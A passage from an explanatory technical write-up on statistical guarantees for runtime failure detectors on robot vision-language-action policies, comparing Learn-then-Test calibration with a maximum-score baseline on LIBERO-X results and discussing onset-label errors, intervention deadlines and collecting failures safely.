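Suppose α = 0.05 and β = 0.7. If 5% of 1,000 rollouts fail, the monitor catches at least 35 of the 50 failures early and raises at most 47.5 false alarms on average, so at least 42% of its alarms are real. That minimum rises to 86% if 30% of rollouts fail and drops to 12% if 1% fail.

A late alarm on a failing rollout also counts as real here, so the bound doesn't show how many alarms are early. The bound also depends on an estimate of r, which can change when the robot starts a new task.

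When β equals α, the formula simplifies to r. The operator then learns no more about an alarm from the guarantee than from the policy's failure rate, and random alarms could satisfy the guarantee.

### Results over 14 runs

The VLA-TuG study tested the method on LIBERO-X in 14 runs. Three runs held out individual tasks, three held out combinations of familiar elements, and eight each held out a whole skill. For each of seven false-alarm targets, the researchers reported the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs.

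On the seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run. The table gives the other results from the study's appendix. "Held" means the measured rate met the target. The shares for Learn-then-Test cover only its certified runs.

| α | β | Certified runs | α held, unseen | β held, unseen | Maximum-score α held, seen | Maximum-score α held, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | 57% | 50% |
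| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 57% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 57% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 71% | 0% |

At a false-alarm target of 10%, Learn-then-Test produced no usable guarantee, even for early-detection targets as low as 10%. This is partly because, with only 66 to 90 successes, a threshold can be certified only if it causes at most one false alarm during calibration, or none in the smaller sets. To certify even 10% early detection, it must also catch about 20 of 100 failures early.

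The 15% row is hardly better, because random alarms would meet its targets. The first informative guarantee is that the detector raises false alarms in at most 20% of successful rollouts and catches at least 35% of failures early. If a policy fails in 30% of rollouts, at least 43% of alarms are real. If it fails in 5%, the guaranteed share is only 8%.

For the targets that the method could certify, it abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. These numbers partly depend on β, which the researchers set to the highest value that at least half of the runs could support. A higher β would have led to more abstentions. The theorem assumes that the operator fixes both targets before seeing the calibration results, so the reported guarantees are slightly weaker than if the researchers had chosen β beforehand.

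The maximum-score method met its target in only 57 to 71% of runs on seen tasks, which is consistent with its guarantee because the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate. At a target of 10%, that average was 9.3%. The expected share of good calibration sets in the earlier example was 55%, close to the observed 57%. The test sets were also small, which adds random error to each measured rate.

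On unseen tasks, where neither guarantee formally applies, Learn-then-Test seems far more reliable than the maximum-score method at the same α. Much of this advantage comes from its stricter threshold. With α = 20%, its certified runs averaged a false-alarm rate of 15.5% and an early detection rate of 37.0% on unseen tasks. The maximum-score method with α = 10% had almost the same averages, 15.6% and 35.3%. An operator could therefore get similar behaviour from the simpler method by halving α, but would have no guarantee on early detection and no warning when the data are too weak.

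The two methods' figures also cover different runs. The maximum-score figures include all 14, while the Learn-then-Test figures exclude runs in which the method abstained, which may have been the hardest. It would be fairer to compare both methods on only the runs in which Learn-then-Test did not abstain.

On unseen tasks, both baselines sometimes exceeded the 21% maximum success rate given in the study's summary. The maximum-score method succeeded in 50% of runs at the 10% target, and in at most 21% at targets of 15% or more. The other baseline, which used SAFE's time-varying threshold, succeeded in 36% of runs at the 10% target and 29% at 15%.

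The results are reported separately for each target, so the exact number of runs in which both held on unseen tasks is unknown. At α = 20%, the false-alarm target held in five of the seven certified runs and the early-detection target in four, so both held in two to four runs. The runs also covered only ten different sets of unseen tasks, because the three that held out individual tasks shared one set and the three that held out combinations shared another.

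The bound on the share of alarms that were real held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70 to 100% of those on unseen tasks. The bound ranged from 58% to 71%, which looks high mainly because more than half of the rollouts failed. In the 15% row, the bound equals the calibration sets' failure rate.

### Onset errors, deadlines and unsafe failures

The early-detection guarantee depends on the accuracy of the onset labels, which a model assigned in the VLA-TuG study. If a label comes too late, an alarm between the true onset and the label is wrongly counted as early. If this happens in 5% of failures, a certified early-detection target of 35% guarantees only 30% relative to the true onsets.

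An operator can protect against late onset labels by moving every labeled onset one second earlier before calibration. If no label is more than one second late, the guarantee then holds for the true onsets too. However, fewer alarms count as early, so the method certifies lower targets or abstains more often.

Even with perfect labels, an alarm at the onset may come too late for the fallback. For the slipping ceramic mug, tightening the gripper still works 0.7 seconds after the onset, but a person would have to start intervening 1.8 seconds before it. Learn-then-Test can use either deadline in place of the onset, and would then certify the share of failures with an alarm by that deadline, provided that someone can determine the deadline for every failed calibration rollout. If the person's deadline usually comes before the score rises, the method will probably abstain, which is a sign to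 the operator that the fallback is too slow.

Provoking real failures is dangerous, so Feldman and colleagues suggest collecting failures in simulation, or having a person end a run when a collision seems imminent. Ending the run avoids the harm, but then no one can tell whether the robot would have recovered. A cautious person will end more runs that would have gone well, and the guarantee then covers runs that person judged dangerous as well as real failures. A guarantee from simulation applies to a real robot only if the robot's scores behave as they did in simulation.

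Better policies make failures harder to collect. At a failure rate of 1%, even the minimum of 22 failures takes about 2,200 rollouts. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, where both policies rarely failed, VLA-TuG blocked part of the camera's view in half of the rollouts. Harder scenes produce failures faster, but the guarantee then applies only to that mixture of scenes. An operator whose robot works with a clear view would need a separate calibration.
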